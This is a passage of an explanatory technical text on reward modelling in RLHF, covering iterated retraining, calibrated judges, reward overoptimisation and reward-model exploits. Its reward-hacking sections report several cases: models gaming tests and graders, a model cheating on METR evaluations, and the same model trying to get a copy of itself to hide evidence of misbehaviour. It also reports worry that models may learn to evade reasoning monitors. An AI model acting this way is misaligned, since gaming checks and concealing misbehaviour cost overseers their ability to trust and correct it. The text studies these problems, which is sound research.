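Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest unhappiness. Bai and colleagues compared the policy's scores with the distribution of scores in the training comparisons. The policy's average score was well within the range of the data on helpfulness prompts, but on harmlessness prompts it had moved into the upper tail, where there were few comparisons to learn from.

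They attribute this partly to how easy it is to be harmless. A policy can score well on a harmful request just by recognising it and refusing to answer, while helpful answers take more skill.

How the data was collected also contributed. Crowdworkers chose the more harmful reply at each turn, so the conversations moved steadily in a harmful direction. The reward model therefore learned mostly what a policy should avoid, and saw few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request, such as explaining the danger or trying to talk the person out of it.

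Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem, but it did not correct the reward model's high scores for evasive replies. For a more complete solution, Bai and colleagues proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply to harmful requests.

### Weekly retraining

Bai and colleagues also collected new data on replies with high scores. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its replies, added these comparisons to the existing ones and trained new reward models from scratch. They trained new policies against these models and repeated the process roughly once a week for about five weeks. This produced 22,000 more comparisons, all for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies more alike, so they collected data from several versions of the policy at once to keep the comparisons varied.

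The new comparisons were harder to rank. The final reward model ranked 74 per cent of pairs correctly when the replies came from the initial model, 70 per cent when an earlier reward model had selected them as the best of several samples, and 67 per cent when they came from the retrained policies.

To test whether the new data helped, they trained two policies with the same settings, each against a reward model trained on about the same amount of data. The first reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's replies. The second learned from about 15,000 of these, 15,000 comparisons of selected replies and 15,000 from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model, so the gain did not come from having more data. But the experiment does not separate the effect of weekly retraining from that of the selected replies,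 which also add data at high scores.

After retraining, the reward model still predicted a much larger improvement in the policy than crowdworkers reported. Part of the difference arose because the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation generated by other models during training, whereas in the test it took part in the whole conversation. Scoring the crowdworkers' actual conversations removed a significant part of the overestimate.

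Another possible cause is that preferences do not add up as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. If A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, the formula implies that 98 per cent of people prefer A to C, even if the scores are well calibrated only for the 2-point gaps. Bai and colleagues tested whether the size of the scores caused the error by using only which response in each pair the reward model scored higher. This made little difference, so the rankings themselves accounted for much of the remaining error.

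### Reweighting old comparisons

New comparisons take time and money to collect. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes retraining on the old ones with different weights. A reward model fitted to the initial policy's answers does not, in general, approach the best fit for the current policy's answers, no matter how many old answers it learns from. The remedy is to give each old answer a weight of

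π_current(y | x)/π_initial(y | x)

so that answers the current policy writes more often count for more. For a pair of independently sampled answers, the weight is the product of their two ratios.

In the citation example, the share of cited answers with an invented source rose from 20 to 90 per cent. Answers with an invented source therefore get a relative weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and those with a real source get 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. With these weights, readers' preference for cited answers in the old data falls from 73 to 49 per cent, and the reward for a citation falls from 1 point to slightly below zero. The weighted estimate is noisier because a few comparisons now dominate it, and it is only about as precise as an unweighted estimate from a quarter as many comparisons.

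The correction is needed here because the reward model cannot distinguish real sources from invented ones. If it could, it would score them differently, and the mixture would matter less. Reweighting also cannot help with answers that the initial policy never generated.

The paper reports that an approximate version, which retrains the reward model only once every k policy updates, significantly outperformed the baseline methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. This version requires the initial policy's probability for every answer in the data, so developers cannot directly use comparisons from an unknown source.

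### Four rounds of retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining in a simulation, where the learned reward could be compared with a known true one. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 or 160 million.

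In each of the four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. The simulated labeller chose the better answer in each pair, a new reward model learned from the choices, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of this procedure and repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

| Part of the procedure | Options compared | Most robust option |
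|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used for the reward model | Latest round; all rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds |
| Reward given to the policy | Latest reward model; mean of all models' scores; lowest score from any model; one model with averaged weights | No clear winner with small models |
| Policy at the start of each round | Original policy; latest policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies | Original policy |

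In the first round, the true reward collapsed when the policy moved far from its starting point, averaging below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, the collapse no longer occurred with any of the three ways of choosing comparisons, and the measured and true rewards were much closer. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth, so the measured reward still overstated the policy's progress.

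The reward model trained on comparisons from all rounds gave the highest true reward, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round it had four times as many comparisons as the one trained only on the latest data. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest data alone, which suggests that the amount of data mattered more than the mix of policies. Training a reward model on the same total number of comparisons from the original policy would show how much of the benefit came from collecting new answers.

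Restarting each round from the original policy worked best because it discarded any exploits learned in earlier rounds. A policy that continued from the previous round had to unlearn them. Its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, and its answers had become less varied. The KL penalty did little to prevent this because each round measured divergence from that round's starting policy. Blending the policies steadily improved results on average but did not fix the worst runs.

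Averages can hide errors at high scores, so Wolf and colleagues also put the measured and true rewards on a common scale and compared their whole distributions. In each of the four rounds, the distributions moved closer together early on, then apart as the policy moved further from its starting point. This happened fastest in the first round.

The simulated labeller was more consistent than a group of people would be, and all the models were small. The results are therefore better evidence about which method to use than about how many rounds a large assistant needs.

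### Combining reward models

Several reward models with different errors may be harder to exploit together than separately. Suppose three models score the false answer D in the ice example at 4, −1 and 0. Taking the mean gives 1, which only partly corrects the first model's error. Taking the minimum gives −1, the correct value, but it can also penalise a good new answer that only one model scores too low.

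Both methods require the scores to be on a common scale. If one model's scores are always 5 points lower than the others', the minimum will nearly always come from that model. Both also require every model to score every answer. Weight averaging instead takes the mean of the models' parameters, so only the resulting single model has to score each answer. If scores were linear in the parameters, this model's score would equal the mean of the original models' scores, but in a deep network the two can differ.

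Wolf and colleagues found that combining the 70-million-parameter reward models from successive rounds had no significant advantage over using the latest one. Taking the mean or minimum of the models' scores worked substantially better with 160-million-parameter models, almost matching the results of pooling all the comparisons. Combining the smaller models may have helped little because the earlier ones had not been trained on the current policy's answers, so including them in the average could bring back errors that the latest model had learned to avoid.

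Combining reward models cannot correct an error that all of them make. For example, if every model adds 1 point for a citation, the mean and minimum of their scores also rise by 1 point.

### A judge that returns probabilities

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a better-calibrated judge produces a better policy. Their judge is a model of about 26 billion parameters that reads a mathematics problem and an answer and then chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". It does not write any text. An extra output layer converts its internal state directly into a probability for each option. Judges can favour whichever option comes first, so the program asks the question in both orders and averages the results. It then converts the average p into a reward:

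r = σ(a · log[p/(1 − p)] + b)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). They fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and kept them fixed throughout training. The values were 1.036 and −0.556, so a raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71.

A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy was trained for 100 steps with GRPO, without division by the standard deviation. A comparison run used an ordinary judge built on the same base language model. This judge used the next-token probabilities of the option letters, with the same order correction and calibration procedure. The program also checked each run's 25,600 answers against the reference answers, but did not give the results to either judge.

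| Reward | Calibration error during training | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| New judge | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Reference answers | – | 76.9% |

The new judge's calibration held up well on a policy it had not seen. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers throughout training, whereas the ordinary judge's was 0.09 to 0.13 below. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge would have pushed the average reward above the share of correct answers.

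The new judge had about half the calibration error of the ordinary one, but the policy trained with it was only 1.3 points more accurate. With one run each, this difference could easily be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that in 57 per cent of the groups, the answers were all correct or all wrong. A judge may still give slightly different scores to the answers in such a group, but these differences carry almost no information about correctness.

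Another reason is probably that GRPO subtracts the group mean, which already removes any error shared by all the answers to a problem. The policy therefore benefits mainly from better rankings and score gaps within a group, where the two judges were more alike. Across all the answers, the new judge ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 95.6 per cent of the time, against 94.3 per cent for the ordinary judge. Its advantage was larger in groups with a single correct answer, which it ranked first 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the ordinary judge.

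### Recalibration when the problems change

The new judge was less well calibrated on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy on 1,758 problems that the untrained model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. In this run, 17 per cent of the answers were correct, but the judge gave them an average probability of 28 per cent of being correct. It still ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 89 per cent of the time.

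The change in success rate should produce much of this overconfidence. Of the answers used to fit a and b, 36 per cent were correct. If the judge scores correct answers as it did before, and wrong answers too, the fall to 17 per cent multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.36, so a score of 0.50 should be 0.27. The same reasoning explains why the judge's scores were slightly too low on the full set of problems, which the policy solved more often.

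The reward in the hard-problem run also gave partial credit for correct steps before the first error. As a result, correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than with an exact checker, which gives 1 and 0. The policy reached 74.1 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.3 after training with reference answers, a difference that could also be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting a and b on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. They found that 100 labels were enough to reduce the judge's calibration error on computer code from 0.142 to 0.090.

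*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses repeated recalibration during training. Its policy makes proposals, and a scorer predicts the gain from each one, using records of earlier results in its prompt. The average real gain equals the average predicted gain plus the average prediction error. As training favours proposals with high predictions, the average predicted gain can rise while the average error becomes more negative.

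To limit this, the system periodically pauses training, carries out some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and adds the real results to the scorer's records. The scorer's parameters do not change, and its records stay fixed until the next pause. The number of real trials does not depend on how many proposals the policy makes during training. Testing highly rated proposals can correct overestimates, but the system learns little about good proposals that the scorer rates too low.

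### Judges in recent large models

Some developers, including those of DeepSeek-V4, now use the policy as its own judge. If such a judge uses the policy's current parameters, every update to the policy also updates the judge, so the judge keeps up with the policy without separate retraining. However, the reward for the same answer can drift, and the judge shares the policy's blind spots. Rescoring a fixed set of answers of known quality would detect the drift and some of the blind spots.

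According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, Kimi K2 also criticises its own answers, using rubrics and paired comparisons. They found nothing about the judges' calibration in the technical reports for DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 or Kimi K3, though the Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. The developers of the earlier DeepSeek-R1 avoided the problem on reasoning tasks by not using neural reward models, because of the resources they require and the risk of reward hacking.

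### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Developers can train these judges with reinforcement learning by rewarding verdicts that match human choices, but this reward does not depend on the reasons. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the reasons get worse under such training even as the verdicts improve slightly.

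Their judge compares two answers in four stages. It lists the important differences between them, turns these into criteria, applies each criterion to both answers and then chooses a winner. To check the reasons, a second language model compares the listed differences and criteria with a set of reference reasons. If there are K reference reasons, the reward for a judgment is

R = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (sum of match scores)/K

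Each match score is between 0 and 1. For example, a correct verdict with match scores of 1 and 0.5 against four reference reasons earns 0.375. Each claim can match only one reference reason, so one vague statement cannot count several times. The program uses only the first K claims, so listing dozens of differences does not help.

Chen, Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge in several ways and tested it on comparisons from HelpSteer3, a collection of human judgments. "Unsupported" in the table is their measure of correct verdicts reached without matching reasons.

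| Reward for the judge | Correct verdicts | Reference reasons found | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Verdict only | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Verdict and reasons added | 75.8% | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| Verdict and reasons multiplied | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Rewarding only the verdict also lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.5 to 71.8 per cent, while multiplying in a score for the reasons raised it to 76.1. RM-Bench contains differences in style that can distract a judge from the content, so the drop supports the explanation that the judge had started to rely on superficial features, such as length and formatting, and to invent criteria to justify doing so. A judge like this could pass an ordinary accuracy test and still be easy for a policy to exploit.

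Adding the two rewards worked less well because the judge could still receive some reward for plausible reasons when it chose the wrong answer. Including the reasons in the reward also restores a training signal when every verdict in a GRPO group is correct, because better-supported judgments receive higher rewards.

Language models wrote the reference reasons for both training and testing, so a high match score partly reflects agreement with another model. The improvement in verdicts is more convincing, because people supplied the preferences behind them.

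## Reward hacking: when the score rises and quality falls

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the scorer overrated it. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely in both cases, so it selects for the scorer's errors as well as for quality. An error that hardly matters on ordinary answers can dominate the scores after thousands of updates.

### Selecting for errors

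Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent random error. Both follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. If a program samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is on average 3.5 points above the mean, but the answer's true reward is only 1.8 points above it. The rest is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that under these assumptions the share of a high score that reflects real quality is

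Var(true reward)/[Var(true reward) + Var(error)]

The share rises from 50 to 80 per cent with an error variance of 0.25. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

A language model can exploit random error. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's published assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case where the model measured the same code repeatedly to get a lucky low result. If the measurements follow a bell curve, keeping the best of eight improves the result by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, without any change to the code.

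If all errors were independent of quality in this way, the true reward would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. The true reward falls when the highest scores go to worse answers, as with answer D in the ice example.

### Measuring the rise and fall

To measure this, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, so that they could compute a true reward for any answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of the labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy from the GPT-3 family against each small model, while measuring the true reward with the large one.

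They compared two kinds of optimisation. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For both they measured the distance from the original policy as

d = √KL

where KL is the divergence of the optimised policy from the original. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. In PPO without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to training time.

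In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. With the original policy's average set to zero, these formulas fitted the true reward R:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b determines how quickly exploitation of errors cancels it. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, not from a theory of why rewards should behave this way. But the best-of-n formula, which they proposed from data with n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

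### Finding the peaks

The true reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, R = ad − bd², so

a − 2bd = 0, which gives d = a/(2b)

and a maximum reward of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, R = ad − bd log d, so

a − b log d − b = 0, which gives d = exp(a/b − 1)

At this distance log d is a/b − 1, so the maximum reward is b times d.

With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at 1 when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, the true reward falls to 0.66, even though the chosen answer has a higher score.

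For reinforcement learning, the table uses a = 1 with two values of b.

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward, b = 0.4 | True reward, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 | 3.09 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 | 2.81 |

With b = 0.4, the reward peaks at d = exp(1.5), or 4.5, and all the improvement is gone by d = 12.2. Reducing b to 0.3 moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises the maximum reward by 73 per cent. A training run that stops at d = 10 is close to its best if b = 0.3, but has lost more than half its peak gain if b = 0.4.

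### What moves the peak

In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of a fitted every reward model, while b fell smoothly as the models grew, roughly with the logarithm of their size. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with size. Larger reward models gave a higher true reward, but it still eventually declined with all of them.

More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the true reward substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

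Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. The gap between measured and true reward was also nearly the same for both. The larger policy started from a higher true reward and gained less.

Gao and colleagues also used the formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the total true reward is

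k · (d/k)[a − b log(d/k)] = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the maximum gain. Gao and colleagues expect this optimistic prediction to fail once the rounds become short enough.

Gao and colleagues used a simulated judge that was consistent and came from the same model family as the models being tested. Human judges disagree with each other and can be misled, so the researchers regard their measurements as a lower bound on the problem. The experiments used models from several years ago, so the values of a and b should not be applied to current systems.

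### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is the usual way to keep a policy near answers that the scorer judges accurately. Gao and colleagues found that in their runs the penalty had only the same effect as stopping early. At a given distance d, the true reward was the same whatever the strength of the penalty, but the measured reward was higher with a penalty than without. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings. Lambert is more favourable, and writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance.

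*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are common enough. This depends on how quickly the probability that the reward exceeds a threshold t falls as t increases. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than every exponential, as 1/t³ does, and light-tailed if it falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as exp(−t).

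Suppose a policy raises the total probability of answers that score above t to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more, since the extra answers each score at least t. The table shows the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one.

| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL with a heavy tail, 1/t³ | KL with a light tail, exp(−t) |
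|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

The divergence needed for this gain stays near 10 with the light tail but shrinks towards zero with the heavy tail, so no penalty coefficient β is large enough to prevent the change. In the last row the policy behaves exactly as before 99.99 per cent of the time, so if the extreme scores are errors, the average true reward has hardly changed while the measured reward has risen by at least 10. The earlier formula for the best policy also fails for a heavy-tailed reward, because its normalising constant Z, the sum of π_ref exp(r/β), is infinite.

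The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a tail of 1/t³, only one answer in a billion scores above 1,000 at the start of training, so a run that samples a few million answers would probably never produce one. The run could still reach such scores gradually if answers with moderately inflated scores led towards answers with extreme ones.

### Light tails are not enough

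Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality. If the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises it without limit. This result requires independence, which they think real reward models violate.

One of their examples shows why. True quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scorer is exactly right about answers with a quality above 1 or below −1, and its errors on the answers in between have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. These errors are light-tailed and do not favour any level of quality on average. Yet among answers that score 5, those of middling quality outnumber the truly excellent ones by about 4,800 to 1, and the average quality is only 0.33. Raising the score further can never bring the average above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1. In either case,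 quality stops improving.)

Kwa and colleagues tested a real reward model, Starling 7B, on 16,000 short texts generated by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. Scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but the highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

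Extreme errors therefore probably do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that features that wrongly raise the score also tend to make answers worse. A KL penalty can slow the policy's movement towards such answers, but the penalty does not depend on whether an answer is good or bad. Limiting the range of the reward removes heavy tails, but like the KL penalty, it does not fix cases where the reward model ranks answers in the wrong order.

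### What the training chart hides

Hacked rewards can look healthier than correct ones. In the ice example, the correct scores have a variance of 1.25, while the scores in the reward-hacking column have a variance of 2.19. The groups are not uniform, the advantages are large and the average reward rises, so a check for saturation would not detect the problem.

Normalisation can hide even the rise in score. GRPO subtracts each group's mean reward, so the average normalised reward is zero at every step. In the reward-hacking column, the average raw score rises after one update, but a chart of the average normalised reward would stay flat. It would also stay flat if the policy really improved, so developers need to record the raw scores too.

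Raw scores alone do not distinguish improvement from hacking. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma recommends responding to this pattern by first checking the separate parts of the reward and the model's behavior.

Detecting reward hacking requires a measure that does not contribute to the reward, such as new human comparisons, tests the policy never trains on, or a second reward model like the one Bai and colleagues trained on separate data. If developers add this measure to the reward, the policy will start to exploit its errors too. Using it to choose the best of many checkpoints has a milder version of the same effect, because the top score is partly luck. The final result should therefore come from a different test.

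### Reward models that prefer the worse answer

Current reward models make many errors that a policy could exploit. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built RewardHackBench, a test made up of 1,203 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is sound, and the other contains a deliberate flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing step of reasoning.

For 784 of the pairs, two attorneys prepared questions and sound answers about law, policy and compliance, and a language model rewrote each answer to add one flaw. Law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers were only 1 per cent longer on average, so a preference for length can't explain the errors. The other 419 pairs came from an existing general test. The table shows how often eight reward models preferred the sound answer on the 967 pairs set aside for testing. Random choice would score 50 per cent.

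| Reward model | Parameters | All pairs | Worst of 13 types | Flaw in the worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | False or unsupported authority |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% | Answers a different question |
| GRM (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | Caveats removed |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% | False or unsupported authority |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% | Polished style hides errors |
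| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% | False or unsupported authority |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | Caveats removed |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% | Faulty reasoning |

The average hides the errors that matter most for training. GRM was right on every pair for one type of faulty reasoning, but it preferred the overconfident answer almost four times out of five when the only flaw was a missing caveat. Training a policy against it would strongly reward dropping caveats. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, since the largest model did worse overall than two smaller ones.

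The paper's remedy changes only the weight vector w that turns an answer's hidden state h into a score. For each type of flaw that the model handles badly, the method takes the pairs it got wrong and averages the difference in h between the flawed and the sound answer. This gives a direction associated with the flaw. If P projects a vector onto all the directions found, the new weights are

w' = w − αPw

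With α = 1, movement along these directions no longer affects the score. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, which make the edited model subtract points for features it used to reward.

On the types of flaw chosen for correction, the average rate of preferring the sound answer rose from 62 to 86 per cent. (These averages come from the results for each model; the paper's introduction gives a slightly smaller gain of 21.1 points.) The better of two fine-tuning methods reached 70 per cent. On other types of flaw, the average rose by 1 point, though the rate fell slightly for three of the eight models.

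This method repairs a known weakness with little effort, but it needs examples of each flaw in advance, and the pairs are fixed. A policy trained against the edited model would keep producing new kinds of answer, including some whose flaws lie outside the removed directions.

### Gibberish with a high score

Reward models can also give very high scores to meaningless text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with GRPO to raise a reward model's score. They transformed its output so that the search could go beyond ordinary language, and used no KL penalty. The attack needed only the scores, not the reward model's parameters.

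The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The table gives average scores on 100 prompts.

| Text | Average score | Scored above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish, first version of the attack | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, second version | 43.78 | 100% |

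By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 26 points implies that fewer than one reader in 100 billion would prefer GPT-5's answer. The reward model gives random tokens low scores, so it does not generally reward strange text. It makes errors on particular texts that optimisation can find but ordinary test answers and random samples miss.

An ordinary policy is unlikely to produce this gibberish, because it starts from fluent language and a KL penalty strongly discourages text this improbable. Anyone who read a sample would also notice the problem at once. The flawed legal answers in RewardHackBench are more worrying for everyday training, because a policy can reach them with small changes and a reader may not spot the error. The gibberish mainly shows that a good benchmark rank is a poor guide to how a reward model behaves under optimisation.

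### Combining verifiers with learned scorers

Replacing learned scores with automatic checks wherever possible leaves fewer errors to exploit. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined the two at ByteDance and tested the result on models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. Programs checked some tasks, for example by running computer code. For the rest, a language model trained to compare two answers, called a generative reward model, compared the policy's answer with a reference. On reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. Open-ended tasks have no such answer, so a Bradley-Terry reward model chose the best of several answers by the initial model as the reference.

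In the first run, overall test scores peaked at about step 3,500 and then fell. Adding 5 million new prompts to the original million had not improved the results. About 90 per cent of the new prompts received scores above 0.5, which was supposed to mean that the policy's answer beat the reference. The researchers read the answers and found that many were worse than the reference, and that hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

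Test scores on tasks checked by programs improved throughout training. On tasks scored by the generative reward model, they improved until about step 2,800 when the model had correct reference answers and until about step 2,100 when it did not, and then declined. These groups contain different tasks, which may explain part of the difference, but the pattern is consistent with a firmer reference leaving less room for error.

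The researchers then kept only the 10 per cent of new prompts with the lowest scores and trained on coding and mathematics before adding the other tasks. This raised the larger model's average from 34.0 to 35.4 on the harder of two test sets. In human evaluations its overall score rose from 64.4 to 67.6. The gains were largest in science, mathematics and coding, while those in creative writing and instruction following were too small to rule out chance. Keeping 20 or 50 per cent of the new prompts instead of 10 gave worse results.

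Shen and colleagues made better use of the period before reward hacking began, but open-ended tasks still depended on the scorer that failed first. That scorer also gave nearly equal scores to answers that differed only slightly. Once a policy has learned the large differences, the reward signal is saturated, and the remaining gaps in score may be mostly error.

A learned reward model can remain useful through more training than a fixed rule. In experiments on mathematics and a range of other subjects, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) found that training with a rule-based reward became unstable and eventually got worse, while training with a learned reward model kept improving. This is probably because correct answers outside simple calculations can take many forms, and a fixed rule rejects some of them. How well a reward resists hacking depends on how completely it checks the task, and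 a rule does not necessarily check more completely than a learned model.

### Cheating on automatic tests

A program that runs tests can report their results correctly and still measure the wrong thing. An agent that can edit files and run code may be able to pass the tests by finding the expected answers or interfering with the check instead of doing the task.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported how much this can distort a measurement. It was estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method the task did not allow. It detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended almost entirely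 on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. In training, a checker that failed to detect the cheating would in effect use the last method, counting every such attempt as a success and rewarding it.

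This finding comes from an evaluation, so it does not show what in training caused the behaviour. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

### Evidence from training

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) offers more direct evidence on whether reinforcement learning causes hacking. It gave identical tasks to two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and found much more hacking in R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. This is only one pair, and the comparison does not completely isolate reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek also trained V3 further from the base model the two share.

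*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* describes a more direct experiment, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on many of the company's own training tasks that were vulnerable to reward hacking. The model learned to hack them. The researchers chose vulnerable tasks on purpose to approximate a training run without their usual precautions, so the result does not show how often hacking occurs in Anthropic's normal runs. They also say that the industry lacks a general solution to reward hacking.

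Developers also see signs of hacking in ordinary training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September 2026 review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes passages that OpenAI models wrote during training as they worked out how to pass coding tests without doing the task. OpenAI's alignment blog reports that versions of several frontier models saved during training reason explicitly, without any special prompt, about what the grader will reward. The blog calls a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may do honest work as long as the grader checks it well, so its test results can look normal until it meets a weak check.

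Written reasoning can therefore serve as a measure outside the reward. The *Reward Hacking* digest reports that Anthropic used automatic summaries to review several hundred thousand training transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview. METR commends OpenAI for not training against its models' reasoning, since penalising suspicious thoughts would push a model to conceal them. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI detected and reported such behaviour, but says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring.

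## Bounded and discrete rewards

A reward can separate answers too little or too much. *PAPO* (2026) points out that a program that returns only 0 or 1 gives a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess the same reward. A learned reward model, by contrast, rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so the policy can increase its reward by switching to an answer that is no better.

Developers can reduce unwanted separation between scores by bounding the reward, which squeezes high scores together, or by making it discrete, which replaces the scores with a few levels.

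### The chance of beating a reference answer

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a bounded reward called Preference As Reward (PAR). The program scores the policy's answer, r, and M reference answers to the same prompt, r₁ to r_M, written by the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The policy then receives

reward = (1/M) Σ sigmoid(r − r_m)

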